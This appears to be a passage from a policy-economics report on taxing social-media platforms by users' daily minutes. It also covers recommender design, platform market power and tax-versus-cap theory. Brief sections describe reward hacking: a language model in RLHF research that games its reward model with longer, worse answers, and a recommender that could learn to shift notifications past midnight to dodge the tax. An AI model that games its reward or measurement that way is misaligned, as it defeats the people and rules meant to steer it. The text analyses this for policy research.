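The estimate may be too high, however, because some people exceed their ideal use by more than others. If harm grows with the square of the excess, a few people with a large excess account for most of it. For example, if half of users had no excess and the other half had 96 minutes, the average would still be 48 minutes, but a coefficient of just under 0.005 would produce a loss of 22 cents. But the estimate also leaves out harm to other people, and including it would raise the rate. The estimate also measures excess from each person's own ideal rather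 than from 60 minutes, and the evidence on hours of use doesn't establish that each extra minute does more harm than the last.

The student essay suggests using AI to analyse platform data and find how well-being varies with time spent. This analysis would give more precise correlations but would not establish causation.

### The comparison with alcohol

Economists have studied a similar problem with alcohol, where the tenth drink of an evening does more damage than the first. Griffith, O'Connell and Smith (2018), in *Tax design in the alcohol market*, cite figures showing that frequent binge drinkers make up 7% of the American population and drink 45% of the alcohol consumed by adults. In their model, the ideal tax charges each drinker a rate equal to their own marginal harm, the same rule as above.

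They regard such personal rates as infeasible in practice. A shop selling a bottle of wine doesn't know how much the customer has already drunk that week. If everyone has to pay the same rate, the best one is:

single rate = average marginal harm + (covariance of marginal harm and response) / (average response)

The formula amounts to an average of marginal harm, weighted by each drinker's response, which is the amount they cut back when the tax rises by one unit. Suppose a light user's last minute on social media does no harm and a heavy user's does 2 cents of harm. If a tax of 1 cent a minute would reduce the light user's use by 5 minutes and the heavy user's by 15, the best single rate is (0 × 5 + 2 × 15)/20 = 1.5 cents a minute. That rate is 0.5 cents too low for the heavy user and 1.5 cents too high for the light user.

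Griffith and colleagues estimated the corresponding rates for Britain from household shopping records. Heavy-drinking households, those buying more than the government's recommended limit, were 19% of the total and bought 60% of the alcohol. There is little evidence on how fast harm rises with drinking, so the economists repeated their calculations for eight curves relating the two. If every drink does the same harm, the best single rate is 27p per 10 ml of pure alcohol. With the steepest curve, a drink does eight times as much harm to someone who has 40 a week as to someone who has 8, and heavy drinkers cause 95% of the total harm. The best single rate is then 37p, which light drinkers also pay.

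Governments can target heavy drinkers a little better by taxing what they tend to buy. In the model, the best rate on strong spirits is over 40p when heavy drinkers cause more than 80% of the harm. With the steepest curve, varying the rates by type of drink adds about £400 million to the welfare gain.

A platform records how long each account has been active that day, while a wine shop has no such record of its customers' drinking. The authority can therefore apply rising rates to each account directly, without guessing from the type of product who the heavy users are. This is probably the strongest argument for putting a convex tax on minutes even though no country could put one on drinks.

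The alcohol study also found that when one drink became more expensive, the heaviest drinkers mostly switched to another. A 1% rise in the price of all alcohol reduced their purchases by 0.96%, compared with 2.26% for the lightest drinkers. Heavy users of social media might likewise move to another app if only one platform made its feed less engaging, which is a reason to tax all close substitutes at once.

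### Assessing users, firms and days

The calculations so far apply the schedule to each user separately. A law could instead apply a rising schedule F to a company's total minutes, X. The tax would still be convex, but each additional minute would add F′(X) to the company's tax, whether it came from a light or a heavy user. Romer's and Murphy's schedules for advertising revenue also have the same marginal rate for all users.

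Suppose platform A has 8 million users who each spend 30 minutes a day, and platform B has 1 million users who each spend 240. Both supply 240 million minutes a day, so they would owe the same under any tax on total minutes. Under the worked schedule, A owes nothing and B owes $3.24 million a day. A tax on total minutes penalises A for having many users and gives B no particular reason to look after its heaviest users.

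Some harm does depend on totals. Kaplow and Shavell discuss a city where many firms emit sulphur dioxide and the damage depends on their combined emissions. Each firm's tax rate should then equal the marginal harm at the city's total emissions. If the firms are small, each faces an essentially flat rate, because no single firm changes the total by much.

The pressure to join that Bursztyn and colleagues found among students also depends on a total, the number of users. A law could therefore address that harm with a flat charge per user and add a rising charge on each user's excess minutes. A convex tax on a company's total minutes is poorly suited to both the pressure to join and the harm from individual overuse.

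The same difficulty arises when one person uses several apps. Under the worked schedule, someone who spends 180 minutes a day on one app costs the platform 144 cents. If they spend 45 minutes on each of four apps, no platform pays anything, though they may be just as tired the next morning. The right rate on each app would depend on the time spent on the others. For polluting firms, Kaplow and Shavell suggest adding up everyone's reports at the end of each period and then setting the rate, or announcing a rate based on earlier reports. For individuals, this would require the same linked record of everyone's accounts that makes personal thresholds so intrusive. A cruder solution would be to lower the threshold on every platform, but platforms would then pay too much for people who use only one app.

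The length of the assessment period also affects how much a platform owes. If someone spends 240 minutes on an app on both Saturday and Sunday and none on weekdays, the platform owes 648 cents for the week under daily assessment. If the authority averages the same use over seven days, it comes to about 69 minutes a day, and the platform owes 5 cents. Daily assessment makes sense for harms such as lost sleep, which lighter use on other days can't undo. Weekly or monthly assessment suits habits better and doesn't penalise the platform for a single day of heavy use.

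### Buchanan's objection

In 1969 the economist James Buchanan objected that a Pigouvian tax can do more harm than good when the polluter is a monopolist. A monopolist already sells less than a competitive industry would, to keep its price up, and the tax makes it sell even less.

Suppose a factory can sell Q units at a price of 10 − Q dollars. Each unit costs $2 to make and does $2 of harm to the neighbours. The best output is 6 units, where the price equals the full cost of $4 per unit. A monopolist produces only 4, because selling a fifth would lower the price of the others too much. A tax of $2 per unit reduces output to 3, and the total benefit to society falls from $16 to $13.50.

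The objection doesn't rule out every tax on a monopolist. If each unit did $6 of harm instead, the best output would be 2 units, and a tax of $4, still less than the harm, would achieve it. *Market structure, pigouvian taxation, and welfare* (Goel and Hsieh, 1997) similarly finds that these taxes may still be useful under monopoly if the distortion from market power is small.

O'Connell and Smith, in *Optimal sin taxation and market power*, estimate that market power lowers the best tax rate on sugary drinks in Britain, and that a government that ignores market power gets a welfare gain 40% smaller than it could have had. The working-paper version adds that profit margins on the taxed products matter only relative to those on the untaxed alternatives. If people switch from a taxed drink to an untaxed one that is also overpriced, the tax doesn't make the problem of high prices much worse.

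For users of a free app, the objection mostly fails at its first step. The platform charges them no price that it could keep up by holding back minutes, and it wants them to use the app more. The lack of a price also matters for the question Hemel (2017) raises in *Monopoly Power, Political Power, and the Market for Bads*, which is whether antitrust authorities should let two makers of a harmful product merge when a Pigouvian tax is politically impossible. Such a merger is attractive because higher prices would reduce consumption, but a merger between two free apps might not raise any price that users pay.

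Advertisements are a kind of price, though, since users put up with them in return for the service. A dominant platform can show more of them, which drives some people away. Its market power may then keep use down somewhat, as Buchanan's argument requires. A threshold limits the damage from the tax because it doesn't change the incentive to serve light users.

Buchanan's objection applies more directly to advertisers, who do pay money. A dominant platform may hold back advertising space to keep prices high, and a tax that cuts heavy use removes more of that space. Suppose advertisers would pay 1.5 cents for another minute of a user's attention, but the platform gains only 1 cent from it because the extra space lowers its other prices. If the minute does 2 cents of harm, the right marginal rate is 1.5 cents rather than 2, because the platform's gain is half a cent less than what advertisers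 would pay. This half-cent reduction would be smaller if advertisers could easily move to other media with similar market power.

Market power on a free platform can also show up in the design of the product. Bhargava (2023), in *If It’s Enraging, it is Engaging*, models a platform that earns money from attention and chooses how addictive to be. A more addictive design puts some users off but holds the rest for longer. The share of people who use a monopoly platform and the revenue it earns from each are:

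share of people using it = κ + Q/(δa), up to a maximum of 1

revenue per user = μe^(−λ/a)

Here a is the addictiveness of the design and Q is the value of the content. κ is the share of people whom addictive design draws in, and δ is how strongly the others dislike it. μ is the most the platform could earn from each user, and λ is how hard it is to turn addictiveness into money.

With the invented values κ = 0.3, Q = 1, δ = 1, μ = 1 and λ = 2, when a platform raises a from 2 to 5, the share of people who use it falls from 80% to 50%. But revenue per user rises from 0.37 to 0.67, so total revenue rises from 0.29 to 0.34. This monopolist serves too few people and keeps its users on the platform for too long. A convex tax on each user's minutes would make keeping them that long less profitable, and if the platform responded with a milder design, some of the people it had put off would return.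 The tax would then reduce the distortion from market power instead of adding to it, which is the opposite of Buchanan's result.

Bhargava would also use the revenue to strengthen competition. An engagement tax on the free platform would subsidise subscriptions to a rival that charges its users and avoids addictive design. In the model, the rival can compete without the subsidy under standard conditions, but it struggles when people mainly want to use the platform everyone else uses.

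## Predicting what the recommender would learn

A rate schedule changes what the platform earns from a minute of use, but users would notice a difference only if that change reached the recommender. If the platform earns r from a minute before tax and owes t(x) for a user who has spent x minutes, one more minute is worth:

after-tax reward = r − t′(x)

Under the previous section's schedule, with r at 1 cent, the reward is 1 cent up to 60 minutes, half a cent at 85 minutes, zero at 110 minutes and negative after that.

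No company is known to have trained a recommender on such a reward, so most predictions about the feed are derived from the tax schedule or from economic models. The main evidence from a live system comes from Facebook's 2018 change to its ranking weights. Some experiments on language models also show what happens when a reward flattens out.

### When the order of the feed changes

If the ranking score contains only expected minutes, the tax changes very little at first. A 10-minute item beats a 4-minute item by 10 to 4 when a minute is worth 1 cent, and by 1 to 0.4 when it is worth a tenth of a cent. Multiplying every score by the same positive number never changes the order. Past 110 minutes the multiplier turns negative and the order reverses, so the items that hold the user for the shortest time come first. (Engineers would presumably have the app suggest a break instead of filling the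 feed with dull posts.)

The order can change much earlier if the score has a second term. Suppose the platform also estimates each item's retention value, meaning what the item adds to profit from the user's future visits. Item A holds the user for 10 minutes and has a retention value of 1 cent. Item B holds the user for 4 minutes and has a retention value of 5 cents.

| Minutes so far today | Value of one more minute (cents) | Score of item A | Score of item B |
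|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 | 11 | 9 |
| 85 | 0.5 | 6 | 7 |
| 110 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| 150 | −0.8 | −7 | 1.8 |

The two items tie when a minute is worth two-thirds of a cent, which happens at about 77 minutes. The user sees item A first until then and item B first after that.

These scores apply the tax rate at the start of an item to all of its minutes, although the rate rises while the user watches. Subtracting the exact tax lowers the scores of long items and makes the tie occur earlier, at about 70 minutes. The ranking under a score based only on minutes can also change slightly before 110 minutes. For a user at 100 minutes, a 10-minute item earns 10 cents and adds 9 cents of tax, for a net gain of 1 cent, while a 20-minute item earns 20 cents and adds 20 cents of tax, for no net gain.

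A bigger problem is that the example leaves retention value untaxed. Suppose the user would spend 240 minutes a day on future visits. Without the tax, each of those days would bring in 240 cents. With it, the most the platform can keep is 85 cents, by holding the user to 110 minutes. If retention values shrink in the same proportion, to about 35% of their old level, then item A scores 5.4 and item B scores 3.8 when a minute is worth half a cent. The order now changes only at about 98 minutes. So the tax reduces the platform's incentive to keep its heaviest users happy as well as to keep them scrolling.

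*Algorithmic Content Selection and the Impact of User Disengagement* (Calvano, Haghtalab and colleagues, 2024) models the choice between immediate revenue and retention in more detail. Each item brings in some revenue and raises or lowers the user's satisfaction. Satisfaction accumulates, and users with more of it are more likely to stay or come back. Accumulated satisfaction is the only part of a user's history that the best policy depends on. The platform gives up revenue to please users when a small increase in satisfaction keeps many more of them. Making it harder to win back users who leave can increase engagement, because the platform then chooses more satisfying items.

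Calvano and colleagues don't include a tax, but its shape would matter in their model, where the objective is the discounted sum of revenue. A flat percentage tax on revenue multiplies every payoff by the same number, so the best policy stays the same. A convex tax on minutes can change the best policy because it reduces some payoffs by a larger percentage than others.

### Why the running total matters

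To apply the after-tax reward, the recommender needs to know how long the user has already spent on the service that day. Vamplew and Foale (2026), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment*, explain the general rule for software agents that learn by trial and error to maximise a non-linear function of their accumulated rewards. In one example, an agent receives four units of one of two goods at random, then chooses which good to receive four more of. Its score is the smaller of its two totals. An agent that tracks what it has received scores 4 every time, while one that sees only its present situation guesses right half the time and averages 2.

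Vamplew and Foale point out that an agent with a non-linear objective, unlike an ordinary one, still needs a reward signal after it stops learning, because it needs the running total of its reward to choose well. They expect providing this signal to be hard for robots that depend on special sensors during training, but not for mostly digital systems. A platform logs the minutes users spend on it, so it should be able to supply the total.

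The method is also well established. *Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026) traces it to 2011 work by Bäuerle and Ott, who added accumulated past costs to the information an agent uses to make decisions. They called this total the stock, and *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) uses it for a wider range of non-linear goals. None of this research tests a recommender, but it suggests that engineers wouldn't need a new kind of algorithm.

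A recommender that isn't given each user's total minutes would learn the average value of another minute across requests. Suppose half of its requests come from users at 20 minutes, when another minute earns the platform 1 cent, and half from users at 120 minutes, when another minute costs it 0.2 cents. If the recommender can't tell these users apart, it will value everyone's next minute at 0.4 cents, as if the law imposed a flat tax of 0.6 cents a minute. It would then show light users item B when item A would earn the platform more. For heavy users, it would count each extra minute as a gain even though the platform was losing money on it.

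Average daily use isn't enough either. Someone who alternates between days of no use and days of 120 minutes averages 60 minutes a day, on which the tax is zero, but the platform owes 36 cents every other day. It therefore has to train the recommender on the average of the daily tax bills, not on the tax due on average daily use.

The total also has to be up to date. If the logs update only overnight, the recommender must estimate today's minutes. In a second example from Vamplew and Foale, an agent can take a safer route that doesn't depend on knowing the total. An agent trained with true totals and then run on estimates averages 2, while one trained to work with estimates takes the safer route and scores 3. A platform with slow logs should therefore train its recommender on the same estimates it will use later.

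### Daily and monthly assessment

The authority taxes the final total for the day, so the value of an early minute depends on how much time the user spends later. If a user would otherwise reach 150 minutes by bedtime, an extra minute at breakfast raises the total to 151 and adds about 1.8 cents to the tax. A recommender that scores each request separately, using the total so far, would value that minute at 1 cent, while one that plans for the whole day would value it at −0.8 cents.

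The short-sighted recommender would show everyone the old feed for the first hour and a milder one later. The far-sighted recommender would show a milder feed from the first minute to anyone it expected to become a heavy user that day. The far-sighted approach seems better for people with a habit, although bad forecasts would give some users the wrong feed.

Daily assessment also creates an incentive to shift use past midnight. At 11:50 p.m., a user who has spent 150 minutes on the platform that day costs it 0.8 cents for each further minute. Ten minutes later, the total returns to zero and a minute is worth 1 cent again. A recommender that could plan ahead and send notifications might learn to let the user leave before midnight and notify them just after it. Lawmakers could avoid most of this by starting the tax day at 4 a.m., when few people are awake.

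Under monthly assessment, the authority would apply the schedule to the user's average daily minutes over the month. The threshold for a 30-day month would be 1,800 minutes, and a further minute would be worth nothing once the total reached 3,300. Someone who spends four hours a day would pass the threshold on the 8th and reach 3,300 minutes on the 14th. A short-sighted recommender would compete for that person's time for nearly two weeks and then try to reduce it for the rest of the month. A far-sighted one would aim for an average of 110 minutes a day from the start.

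Longer assessment periods also weaken the tax's effect on binges. For the user in the previous section who spends 240 minutes on each weekend day and none on weekdays, another minute late on Saturday night costs the platform 2.6 cents under daily assessment. If the authority averages usage over the week, the same minute is worth 0.83 cents to the platform, so the recommender has almost its full incentive to keep the user awake.

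### The case for weaker rewards

The tax reduces what a recommender gains from the minutes users spend, in the hope that it will give more weight to what they value. *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (Holmström and Milgrom, 1991) provides the standard economic argument for this. It models a worker who divides effort among several tasks, some easier to measure than others. If an employer pays generously for the measured task, the worker neglects the rest. A teacher paid by test scores, for instance, may spend less time encouraging curiosity and creative thinking. Tying pay less closely to the measured task can therefore produce better work overall.

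For a platform, the measured task is holding attention, and the neglected one is finding things people are glad to have seen. Let e₁ and e₂ be the effort the company puts into each, and w₁ and w₂ what it earns per unit of effort. A simple version of the model is:

profit = w₁e₁ + w₂e₂ − ½(e₁² + e₂²) − s·e₁e₂

The number s describes how the tasks interact. If s is positive, they use the same engineers or the same places in the feed, so work on one makes the other harder. With the invented values w₁ = 1, w₂ = 0.6 and s = 0.5, the company chooses e₁ = 0.93 and e₂ = 0.13. If a tax halves w₁, e₁ falls to 0.27 and e₂ rises to 0.47. The company more than triples its effort on content that people value, though its reward for that effort hasn't changed.

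This result depends on two assumptions, the first of which is that the tasks compete. If s is −0.5, so that progress on one task helps the other, the same tax lowers e₂ from 1.47 to 1.13. The tasks might help each other in this way if both rely on predicting what people like, since better predictions help a platform both please users and keep them engaged.

The company must also earn something from pleasing users. If w₂ is zero and s is positive, e₂ is zero with or without the tax. Retention, subscriptions and reputation give platforms some reward for satisfying users, but the retention example suggests that the tax would reduce part of that reward too.

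### What a tax on minutes cannot reach

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates a strict test of alignment from Skalse and co-authors. A pair of objectives is "hackable" if switching from one available policy to another can raise the first, such as a system's measured reward, while lowering the second, such as what people wanted from the system. A recommender fails this test if any change of feed could raise the platform's after-tax profit while making users worse off.

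A tax on minutes can't pass this test on its own. Suppose two feeds each hold a user for 100 minutes a day. One consists of infuriating clips that earn 1.2 cents a minute, and the other of friends' posts that earn 1 cent a minute. The platform owes 16 cents in tax on either feed, so the clips remain 20 cents more profitable. No tax schedule based only on minutes can change the platform's choice between two feeds that hold users for the same amount of time.

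When the platform cuts minutes, it cuts the least profitable ones, as in the earlier example where it kept short videos and cut friends' posts. The tax helps most if the least profitable minutes are also the most harmful. That could happen late at night, when tired users may be worth less to advertisers, but there is no general reason to expect it.

The platform can also change how many advertisements it shows. Suppose that an app earns *a* cents of advertising per minute and a user spends 200 − 50*a* minutes a day on it, because more advertisements drive people away. Without a tax, the most profitable choice is 2 cents a minute, which gives 100 minutes of use. Under the worked schedule, it is about 2.27 cents, which gives about 87 minutes. Use falls by 13 minutes, but only because the feed contains more advertisements.

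Making the tax proportional to revenue per minute doesn't remove this incentive. In the same example, the platform would choose about 2.42 cents and 79 minutes, because the tax reduces the value of the time the platform loses by annoying people.

*Pricing, Matching, and Bundling* (2026) finds a similar response in a simulated online marketplace. When the researchers taxed the platform's profits from referring buyers to sellers, the platform raised its joining fees. Fees and advertisements affect people differently, so the simulation supports only the general point that a platform will look for revenue elsewhere.

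A minutes tax may also lead the recommender to favor posts that get likes and shares, as in the earlier example where halving X's weight on viewing time put the post with more likes and replies first. Shares are also valuable under a convex tax because a heavy user's own minutes may be unprofitable, but a post that this person shares can bring in untaxed minutes from friends who have barely used the app.

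### A model of likes and shares

*Ranking for engagement* (Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio, 2026) examines what happens when a platform gives likes and shares more weight in its ranking. In the model, people want to learn a fact, such as how beneficial a vaccine is. Each person starts with an imperfect private estimate, and each news item contains another. Before clicking, users can see only which side an item is on. Most prefer items on their own side, and everyone is more likely to click on items near the top.

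After reading an item, some users "highlight" it (like or share it), but only if it is close to their own view. Users with extreme views are more likely to highlight. The platform adds 1 to an item's popularity for a click and a further η for a highlight, then ranks items by popularity. A higher η therefore gives the most active users more influence over what everyone else sees.

Germano and colleagues measure misinformation as the average distance between the truth and the items people click on, and polarisation as the average distance between the items the two sides click on. Raising η increases both, along with total engagement. In their simulations, raising η from 0 to 100 increases average misinformation from 2.4 to 3.6 and polarisation from 1.8 to 2.8. This happens even though nobody in the model tries to mislead anyone and the supply of news is balanced.

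They then add a flat tax of τ on each highlight. If H is the number of highlights, the platform maximises:

profit = engagement(η) − τH(η)

They conclude that the platform would choose a lower η as the tax rises, which would reduce misinformation and polarisation. The authority would only need to count likes and shares. It would not have to judge the content of posts or dictate the algorithm.

The paper's definitions seem to imply a more abrupt response to a flat tax. Engagement is the sum of clicks and highlights, and each of the N users clicks on exactly one item, so total clicks are always N and profit is N + (1 − τ)H(η). If τ is below 1, the platform still gains from every highlight and chooses the highest η it can. If τ is above 1, it sets η to zero. A regulator who set the tax slightly too low would therefore not change the platform's choice of η.

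A convex tax could produce a response between these extremes. If the platform owed a tax T(H) whose marginal rate rose with the number of highlights, it would raise η only until T′(H) = 1. This result is a small extension of the model that Germano and colleagues don't report. It gives a reason for rising rates that doesn't depend on marginal harm rising.

In Solferino's model of hate speech, the platform responds gradually to a flat tax because the model assumes that amplification becomes more costly as the platform does more of it. In the paper's calibration, the untaxed platform chooses an amplification level of 0.43. By Solferino's approximation, a tax of 0.04 per unit would lower this by 0.2. A tax could reduce hate speech but not end it in this calibration, because even with no amplification, each person spreading hate speech would recruit two more at the start of an outbreak, compared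 with nearly three at the untaxed level.

Solferino also argues that a tax could stop a temporary surge from becoming permanent. That claim holds only if the same amplification can lead to more than one long-run level of hate speech, which conflicts with the paper's earlier proof that there is only one.

### When the mechanism reverses

In the model by Germano and colleagues, likes and shares do harm because people with extreme views are more active. If everyone is equally likely to highlight what they agree with, most highlights go to fairly accurate items, because most people's estimates are near the truth. Raising η then moves those items up the ranking, which reduces misinformation and polarisation while increasing engagement.

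Germano and colleagues say an engagement tax is unnecessary in this case. Their model implies that the tax would do harm, because a lower η would make accurate items less prominent. The likely examples they give are reviews on TripAdvisor, non-political groups on Reddit and practical advice early in the Covid-19 pandemic.

Germano and colleagues cite data from Bakshy and co-authors on more than 10 million American Facebook users, which suggest that both cases occur. People with strong political leanings posted a disproportionate share of the national news and politics, but not of the sport, entertainment or travel content. A single tax on shares could therefore improve political feeds and make other feeds worse. Germano and colleagues suggest taxing highlights on political or health content more heavily, but someone would then have to classify the posts.

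The platform might also respond by personalising its rankings more. In the model, greater personalisation increases engagement and polarisation whether or not extreme users are more active, though it has little effect on misinformation. A platform that lost engagement because of the tax could try to recover it this way, so Germano and colleagues say that regulators may have to address personalisation as well as engagement.

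### Facebook's 2018 change

In January 2018, Facebook changed its news feed to promote what it called "meaningful social interactions". The new ranking gave more weight to shares and reactions and less to passive measures such as clicks. In the model's terms, Facebook raised η. A tax on minutes that pushed recommenders from viewing time towards likes and shares could have a similar effect.

Germano and colleagues look for the consequences in political surveys. For Italy, they use 26,558 responses that the polling company Ipsos collected between June 2017 and June 2018. They compare people who used the internet to form political opinions with people who didn't, before and after the change. Before the change, 36% of respondents placed themselves outside the moderate centre. Afterwards, this share rose by 4.6 to 5.8 percentage points more among those who relied on the internet than among those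 who didn't. The gap became statistically significant only in the third month.

The same group's affective polarisation (warmth towards one's own side and hostility towards the other) also rose relative to everyone else's. The article puts this increase at 0.9 of a standard deviation, which appears to be an error, since the estimates it reports imply about 0.12.

The American data come from 11,234 responses to Pew Research Center surveys between 2016 and 2019, and allow a more direct comparison between Facebook users and users of other social media. The share of Facebook users who called themselves very liberal or very conservative rose by 4.4 to 7.3 percentage points relative to the other group. The overall share was 19% at the start. One of the four estimates is not statistically significant by the usual standards.

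This is useful evidence because Facebook changed the ranking for everyone, as a tax would. But respondents to the Italian survey weren't asked whether they used Facebook, and Italy held a general election in March 2018. Germano and colleagues report that the Italian results hold when they leave out January to March, which makes the campaign a less likely explanation. The American surveys took place at irregular intervals, which makes it harder to check whether the two groups were already diverging. Facebook also made its rankings more personal in the same update, and the effects of the two changes can't be separated using the surveys.

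Experiments on Facebook in 2020 provide contrary evidence. When Guess and co-authors removed reshared posts from some users' feeds, those users spent less time on Facebook and clicked on less partisan news, but their political attitudes didn't change significantly over three months. Germano and colleagues suggest that three months may have been too short and that changing the feed for a few people misses wider effects. Both explanations are plausible, but it's also possible that the ranking has little effect on attitudes.

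Even if the 2018 change made people more extreme, reversing it might not make them moderate again, just as switching off X's algorithm didn't stop its users from following the activist accounts they had found through it.

### Learning when rewards flatten out

The tax would also change the shape of the reward that a recommender trains on. Under the worked schedule, the platform's income from a user follows a concave curve, rising steadily for an hour, flattening out until 110 minutes and then falling. The closest experiments use language models, which often train on scores from a second model that predicts which answers people will prefer.

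*Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compared several ways of transforming these scores. Without any transformation, a small model's scores kept rising while its answers got worse. By the end, a stronger AI judge preferred its answers to the original model's in only 0.1% of comparisons, after adjusting for length. Its answers had also more than doubled in length, much as a feed can lengthen sessions without improving them.

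The best method in this comparison used a reward that rises quickly at first and then levels off. With it, the judge preferred the trained model's answers 70.8% of the time. Among simpler limits, a fixed ceiling on the reward helped, but clipping scores to within one standard deviation of their running average gave a win rate of zero.

Fu and colleagues suggest that very high scores are the least trustworthy, so a model should gain little from pursuing them. The argument for taxing heavy use is similar, since a user's fourth hour is probably weaker evidence of enjoyment than the first 20 minutes. But part of the improvement came from bounded rewards making it easier for the critic, one component of the training system, to predict future rewards. The gain was smaller with a training method that has no critic, and many recommenders don't have one.

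Flattening a reward, as a tax on minutes does, also doesn't distinguish genuine gains from false ones. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes this criticism of clipping, early stopping and penalties for moving too far from the original model, which "cap the available gain rather than separating clean from dirty progress".

### How creators would respond

A recommender can choose only from what people post, and creators adapt to what it promotes. If heavy users' feeds started to favour item B over item A, creators would have a reason to make shorter videos that bring people back, though it is less clear whether those videos would be better.

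Hu, Jagadeesan and colleagues (2026), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Content in Online Recommender Systems*, model creators who pay a cost for effort and earn a reward each time the platform recommends them. The platform learns from past feedback, and the standard algorithms they study learn more slowly as time passes. A good video today then does little for its creator's chances tomorrow. When the cost of effort rises with its square, the model limits quality as follows:

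quality ≤ learning rate × β/(1 − β)

Here β is how much creators value the next round compared with the current one. If β is 0.9 and the learning rate in round t is 1/√t, quality can't exceed 0.9 in round 100 or 0.09 in round 10,000 (the exact bounds are slightly lower), and effort eventually approaches zero.

A tax on minutes would not fix this, because it changes what the platform values, not how quickly creators benefit from better work. Hu and colleagues find that an algorithm can sustain creators' effort by punishing those whose quality drops. These results are theoretical and cover two families of algorithms. Real platforms also reward creators through followers and direct payments.

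The blog post *Attention Markets, Reward Curvature, and the Case for De-Weaponizing the Information Sphere* describes a different problem with creators' incentives. When early reactions bring a creator's work a larger audience, and therefore more reactions, a little extra effort can bring a much larger reward. Creators then compete by provoking people and posting constantly. The blog post suggests flattening the highest rewards, and cites research by Hao and Ma on China's 2018 cap on actors' pay, after which streaming services competed less for star names and more on quality. It presents its case as a conceptual argument rather than proof.

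A convex engagement tax would reduce the platform's reward from heavy use by any one user, but creators would still benefit from reaching many users. If 100 million people watch the same one-minute clip and none of them uses the platform for more than an hour that day, the platform owes no tax on those views, and going viral pays the creator as well as before.

*Auctioning Attention on Social Networks* (Lee and Sundaram, 2026) simulates a tax on creators instead. Users bid for places in their followers' feeds, and those whose posts score badly for misinformation or toxicity have less to bid with. Like a levy on harmful content, this tax targets harmful posts directly but doesn't address overuse of harmless ones, and it relies on software that can score each post's quality.

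## Choosing between a tax and a cap

Governments that want to reduce the harm from social media have mostly chosen to limit its use rather than tax it. Australia requires platforms to keep under-16s from holding accounts, and the UK plans a similar ban and a night-time curfew for 16- and 17-year-olds. These measures are caps, or legal limits on quantity, and so are daily time limits like the 30 minutes in Senator Hawley's bill. A cap is easier to explain than a tax and seems more certain to work. The theory comparing the two is about fifty years old and was written mainly for pollution and industrial planning, and the evidence from Australia covers only a few months.

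### When a flat tax beats a cap

If a regulator knew exactly what each minute of use was worth to a platform and how much harm it did, a tax and a cap could produce the same result. *Prices vs. Quantities* (Weitzman, 1974) therefore compares how well the two work when the regulator is unsure.

Suppose that each further minute is worth less to the platform than the one before, with the value falling by b cents per minute. Marginal harm rises by d cents per minute. The regulator knows both slopes but may misjudge the overall level of the value, and the variance of this error is σ². It then chooses either the cap or the flat tax rate that works best on average. In this notation, Weitzman's result is:

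advantage of the flat tax over the cap = σ²(b − d)/(2b²)

The tax is better if value falls faster than harm rises, and the cap is better if harm rises faster.

In this invented example, the regulator expects the best level of use to be 110 minutes a day, where another minute is worth 1 cent and does 1 cent of harm. It can cap use at 110 minutes or tax every minute at 1 cent. The true value of every minute is either 0.3 cents higher than expected or 0.3 cents lower, with equal probability, so σ² is 0.09. The table shows use in minutes a day and the average loss to society in cents per user per day.

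| | Value falls faster (b = 0.02, d = 0.01) | Harm rises faster (b = 0.01, d = 0.02) |
|---|---|---|
| Best use, if value is high or low | 120 or 100 | 120 or 100 |
| Use under the cap | 110 | 110 |
| Use under the flat tax | 125 or 95 | 140 or 80 |
| Loss under the cap | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Loss under the flat tax | 0.375 | 6 |

When minutes turn out to be more or less valuable, the platform does not adjust their number at all under the cap, and adjusts it too much under the flat tax. When b is small, many minutes are worth close to 1 cent, so under the flat tax a slight change in value greatly changes the number the platform chooses.

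The worked schedule in the section on rates assumed that every minute earns the same amount, so b was zero, and a flat tax either stopped the platform at the threshold or never stopped it. As b approaches zero, the cap's advantage in the formula grows without limit. Weitzman thought planners who were unsure of the slopes would often prefer quantities, because a badly judged price can do far more damage than a badly judged limit.

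The regulator may also be unsure how harmful use is. This uncertainty affects both policies equally, so it drops out of the formula unless harm and value tend to be high together. If their covariance is c, the tax's advantage shrinks by c/b. Suppose, in the first column of the table, that marginal harm is 0.1 cents higher than expected whenever value is 0.3 cents higher, and 0.1 cents lower whenever value is 0.3 cents lower. Then c/b is 1.5 cents, which turns the tax's lead of 1.125 cents into a deficit of 0.375 cents. Such a link is plausible for recommender systems, as with Kaplow and Shavell's rule for taxing expected harm.

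The tax compares better with a cap when there are several platforms. Suppose n similar platforms all contribute to the same harm, such as one person's lost sleep, and the value of a minute varies independently between them. With b and d measured on their combined use, Weitzman's formula for many producers becomes σ²(b − d/n)/(2b²). In the second column, the tax beats a separate cap on each platform once there are three platforms, because some of the errors cancel out and a single tax rate allows more use on the platforms where it is worth most. But advertising prices probably rise and fall together across platforms, which weakens this effect.

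*Prices versus quantities across jurisdictions* (Weitzman, 2019) finds that the rule still holds when several jurisdictions regulate a shared problem strategically, with each comparing its own slopes. These slopes are hard to estimate because the evidence on hours of use is too weak to establish d, and outsiders don't know how much less a platform earns from a user's later minutes than from earlier ones.

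### A tax that follows the harm

Weitzman compared a single price with a single quantity because they are simple and familiar. He conceded that there was no good reason to rule out a two-tier price or a schedule of prices.

Roberts and Spence (1976), in *Effluent charges and licenses under uncertainty*, proposed a hybrid in which firms receive licences to pollute, get a subsidy for any they leave unused, and pay a higher charge for pollution beyond their licences. As Kaplow and Shavell note, Roberts and Spence showed that this hybrid is better than either a flat tax or a quantity limit alone.

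In the second column of the example, the regulator could license 110 minutes per user, pay the platform 0.8 cents for each unused minute and charge it 1.2 cents for each minute over. If value is low, the minutes between 100 and 110 are worth less than 0.8 cents each, so the platform stops at 100. If value is high, the platform pays the charge and continues to 120. It chooses the best level in both cases. The hybrid is less exact for smaller surprises. If value were only 0.15 cents higher than expected, the best level would be 115 minutes, but the platform would stay at 110.

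Adding more steps would reduce this error, and a smooth convex tax equal to marginal harm would remove it. The platform would then stop at 100, 115 or 120 minutes, as appropriate. Kaplow and Shavell point out that a cap is itself an extreme tax schedule, with a rate of zero up to the limit and an infinite rate beyond it. The regulator is therefore choosing the shape of a tax schedule in either case, and there is little reason to expect marginal harm to jump from zero to infinity at 110 minutes.

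The regulator needs only the expected harm curve to set this tax, not b or σ². The tax beats both alternatives only if the platform responds to its after-tax profit and one platform's harm does not depend on how long the user spends elsewhere.

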